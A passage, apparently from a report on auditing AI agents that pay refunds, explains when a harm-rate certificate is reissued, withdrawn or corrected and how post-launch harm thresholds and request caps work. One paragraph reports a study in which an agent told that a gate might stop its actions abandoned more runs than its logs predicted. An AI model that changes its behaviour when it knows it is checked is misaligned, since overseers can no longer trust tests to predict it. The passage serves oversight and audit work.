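A certificate needs reissuing when the agent or its surroundings change, and withdrawing when someone finds that a condition was false all along. Reissuing can take little work. If the company replaces the agent's model, the auditor can run the new one on the 10,000 logged requests with payments switched off. If the new model still approves them all and the cap on transfers still works, the old numbers apply and only the version and date change. Baheri and Wei's bound covers any agent behind the same filter, so it doesn't require this rerun.

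Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions is enough to require a fresh check. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent in its prompt that a gate might stop its actions, the agent abandoned more runs than predicted from the old logs, on the same tasks and with the same random seeds. Without the announcement, the results were compatible with the logs.

One old screenshot showing the fraud flag is enough to refute the assumption in the certificate's headline. The auditor should then withdraw the certificate the same day, even if nobody yet knows the true harm rate. A harmful refund doesn't by itself contradict the certificate, which allows for 2.92%. If the screening service still has its flags, the auditor can issue a corrected bound later. The withdrawn certificate should stay available, marked as withdrawn, with the reason and date. Editing it would hide what the company relied on, and *Record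 Sufficiency* warns that readers cannot tell a record written later from a rationalisation.

Harm counts after launch can also trigger a withdrawal if the certificate states the threshold. For example, the threshold could be 40 harmful refunds among the agent's first 1,000 requests. The chance of reaching it would be less than 5% if the true harm rate were 3%, and about 96% if it were 5.2%. But the labels for those requests would take about 100 days to become final. By then, an agent handling every request would have processed nearly 11,000 and, at the 5.2% rate, paid about 560 harmful refunds. So if a decisive condition is only assumed, the company should cap the number of requests the agent handles until the first labels are final.
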